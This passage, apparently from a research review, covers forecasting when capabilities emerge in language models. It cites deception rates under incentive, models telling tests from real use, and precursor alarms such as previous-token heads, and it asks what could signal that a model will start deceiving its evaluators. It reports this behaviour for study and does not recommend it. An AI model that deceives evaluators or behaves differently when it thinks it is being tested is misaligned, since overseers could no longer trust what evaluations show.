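Xu and colleagues came closest to a test on deception when they compared models' deception rates with their scores on the most similar capability benchmarks they could find. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol had similar scores on the benchmark for long tasks, but when given a reason to deceive, GLM did so in 94% of those tasks and Sol in 48%. Even a model's deception rate on one kind of task can be a poor guide to its rate on another. Across the nine models, the rank correlation calculated from the published rates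 is −0.13 between deception in tool use and in coding, and 0.67 between deception in tool use and in long tasks. A forecaster would have to know which kind of task a future model will face, and these comparisons cover only existing models.

Predicting one existing score from others can still save time. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a few of a new model's capability benchmark scores to estimate the rest. The estimates depend partly on having similar models and related benchmarks, which are least likely to exist for an ability that has only just appeared.

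The main published attempt to forecast situational awareness is a power law in model size, which fails for some model families. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) made a looser prediction that models would become steadily better at understanding their circumstances and telling tests from real use. Later models did improve at this, but the prediction gave only the direction of change, without a date or score that developers could prepare for.

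### How the date moves with the training method

A forecast of joint onset in training tokens also assumes that developers keep training models in the same way. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained small models on about 100 billion tokens of the same text. Before that, they trained one of the models on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, such as deriving Q from "P implies Q" and P. That model needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model trained from scratch to reach an average of 80% on 17 tasks from the set used in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*

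The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one model with preliminary training reached 80%, which favours those models. But models with and without preliminary training learned from the same text, so the frequency of each skill in that text could not explain the difference. Counting the logic used in preliminary training would not obviously help, because it contained no words to translate or make plural. A developer who had calibrated a forecast on models trained the usual way would have predicted that the models with preliminary training would learn the tasks later than they did.

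### A warning from inside the network

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to forecast when induction would appear within a single training run. Induction is the ability to copy repeated sequences, which models do using induction heads. Before a model can do this, it normally develops a previous-token head, an attention head that brings information from each token to the next. Howe used the appearance of this head as a sign that induction was coming.

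He trained 30 small networks on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. The networks learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training up to that point, and the networks triggered it in almost exactly the order in which they later learned induction. An alarm based on training loss predicted that order equally well but came only 50 steps early, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

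Howe used half the networks to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and all 15 of the others learned induction within it. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed range, 6,525 steps, would have been off by at most 875 steps, or 13%. The precursor improved a forecast that was already fairly good, because the training settings largely determined when the networks learned induction.

A fixed delay between alarm and ability did not work for every setting. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, more than doubled the delay. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at about 84% of the time needed to learn induction, so

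time of onset ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

If the alarm came at step 5,000, joint onset would be forecast for step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed the range before testing it on five new networks with a learning rate he had not used before, and joint onset fell within it in all five.

Howe also checked for false alarms with 33 networks that could not learn induction, because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the original language, the alarm did not go off in the networks trained without repetition. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons. The head formed anyway, and the alarm went off in all ten networks trained on it that could not learn induction. When he changed the alarm to also require an early improvement in copying, there were no false alarms in the 33 networks. With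 so few networks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

This is the clearest case of a date forecast, and it does not require counting anything in the training text. It covers one ability in networks with two layers, although the previous-token head also came first in published versions of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. The same rule would also give fairly little notice, since for an ability that took 90 days of training to acquire, the warning would come around day 76.

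### What could serve as a precursor of deception

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes testing for situational awareness as a precursor of deceiving evaluators, because methods for detecting such deception directly are not mature enough. A model that cannot recognise a test is unlikely to deliberately behave differently during one. But current models already have a good deal of situational awareness, so the proposed test would flag all of them. It could identify models that need closer examination, but not forecast when one of them would begin to deceive its evaluators skilfully.

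As an alarm, theory of mind has the problem that Howe created with his second language. Tracking beliefs helps a model predict ordinary text, so the ability would develop even if the model never learned to deceive anyone. A better alarm might combine theory of mind with an early sign of deception itself, such as a small but growing tendency to change an openly requested lie depending on what the listener knows.

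To find out how often such an alarm is false, researchers would need models that can track beliefs but cannot learn to deceive. Howe could produce the equivalent for induction by removing repetition from the training text. If the composition view is right, removing lies from the training text would not prevent a model from learning to deceive. Removing the text that teaches the components of deception would leave a model that could not follow a story, so the absence of an alarm in that model would not test the alarm's reliability. Companies also usually train a leading model only once, so they would have no similar runs from which to estimate the delay between the alarm and the ability.
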